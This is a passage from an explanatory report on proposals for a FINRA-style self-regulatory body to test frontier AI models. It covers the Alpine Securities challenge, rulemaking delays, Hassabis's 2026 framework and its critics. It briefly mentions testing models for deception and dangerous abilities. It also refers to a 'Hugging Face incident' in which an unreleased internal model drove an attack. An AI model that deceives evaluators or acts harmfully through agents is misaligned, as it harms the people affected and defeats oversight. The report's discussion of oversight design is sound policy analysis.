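Even FINRA's powers are open to legal challenge. In 2022, a FINRA hearing panel ordered the brokerage firm Alpine Securities expelled, partly for misusing customers' money. FINRA later began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm for allegedly violating an order in that case. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution does not let a private body exercise this much government power without more government control.

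In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington found that Alpine would probably win its argument that FINRA could not expel the firm through the fast-track proceeding before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court let the proceeding continue and did not settle Alpine's broader challenges. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. The ruling was preliminary and narrow, but it suggests that a private regulator of AI might need a government agency's review before it could shut a company out of the market.

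Agency rulemaking is also slow. FINRA took 22 months to bring its rule on registering algorithm designers from first proposal into force, even though the rule met little opposition. In the Hugging Face incident, the attack came two months after the first message-board post. FINRA copes by writing broad duties and leaving the details to firms and to guidance. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would face the same complaint FINRA does, that firms do not know how much testing is enough.

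### Proposals for a FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis published the best-known proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14, 2026, while chief executive of Google DeepMind. It calls for a US standards body modeled on a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organization such as FINRA. The industry would provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who release their models for others to use and modify.

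Developers of the most advanced models would at first voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would look for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary.

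Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body to test AI models resembles one by Mark Thomas at Lawfare, a legal publication, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of Microsoft AI, Block and Box quickly supported it, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind. By mid-September the prospects looked worse. Le360 reported that Trump and several allies had again said they did not want to constrain the industry.

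A self-regulator for AI would probably need an act of Congress, even if the industry set it up. Le360 explains that competitors who agree on when to release products could be accused of running a cartel. It also quotes Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, who stresses the SEC's power over FINRA's rules. An AI self-regulator with no agency overseeing it would therefore lack a central part of FINRA's model.

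City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* draws on Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, who argues that companies adopt self-regulation partly because, when it is effective, it reduces the threat of outside regulation. If the federal government keeps promising not to regulate, that threat weakens and companies have less to gain from regulating themselves.

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, draws the opposite lesson from financial history. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), he accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. FINRA itself operates under the SEC, which supports his argument. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objects to a small group of AI companies setting the rules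 for everyone.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body modeled on FINRA could work, but they worry about its independence. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluation with the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In their design, no industry money would go towards deciding what counts as safe, though companies could pay for shared testing equipment. They also say an AI regulator's tests would soon produce information that is itself a national security asset, which would make the regulator a target for spies. FINRA's examinations have never produced such information.

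Amodei would instead follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wants a federal agency that could block the release of AI models from the agency's first day. A federal agency would avoid the question, raised in the Alpine case, of how much power a private body can exercise, although companies could still challenge its decisions in court. The body Hassabis proposes might more easily pay the salaries that attract experts.

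Hassabis also wants the body to update its tests frequently, perhaps every quarter at first. Under FINRA's procedures, a new pass mark would normally count as a rule change, and the SEC could take up to 240 days to decide on it. Two more quarterly updates could fall due before the SEC approved the first. Congress could avoid this delay by letting technical updates take effect at once and giving the agency 60 days to suspend them, as the SEC can already do with some of FINRA's filings.

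The proposals copy FINRA's form more than the duties it places on firms. FINRA requires firms to supervise their trading algorithms and examines how well they do it. It does not test the algorithms or approve them before firms use them. The body Hassabis proposes would mainly test models, while encouraging developers to adopt practices such as strong cybersecurity and vetting of key staff. Neither the tests nor those practices would require a hospital or a property manager to name a supervisor for its agents or limit what the agents can do.

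A pre-release review would also have missed the model that drove the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. To cover such a model, the body would need rules on how developers supervise agents inside their own labs, and examiners who could check compliance.
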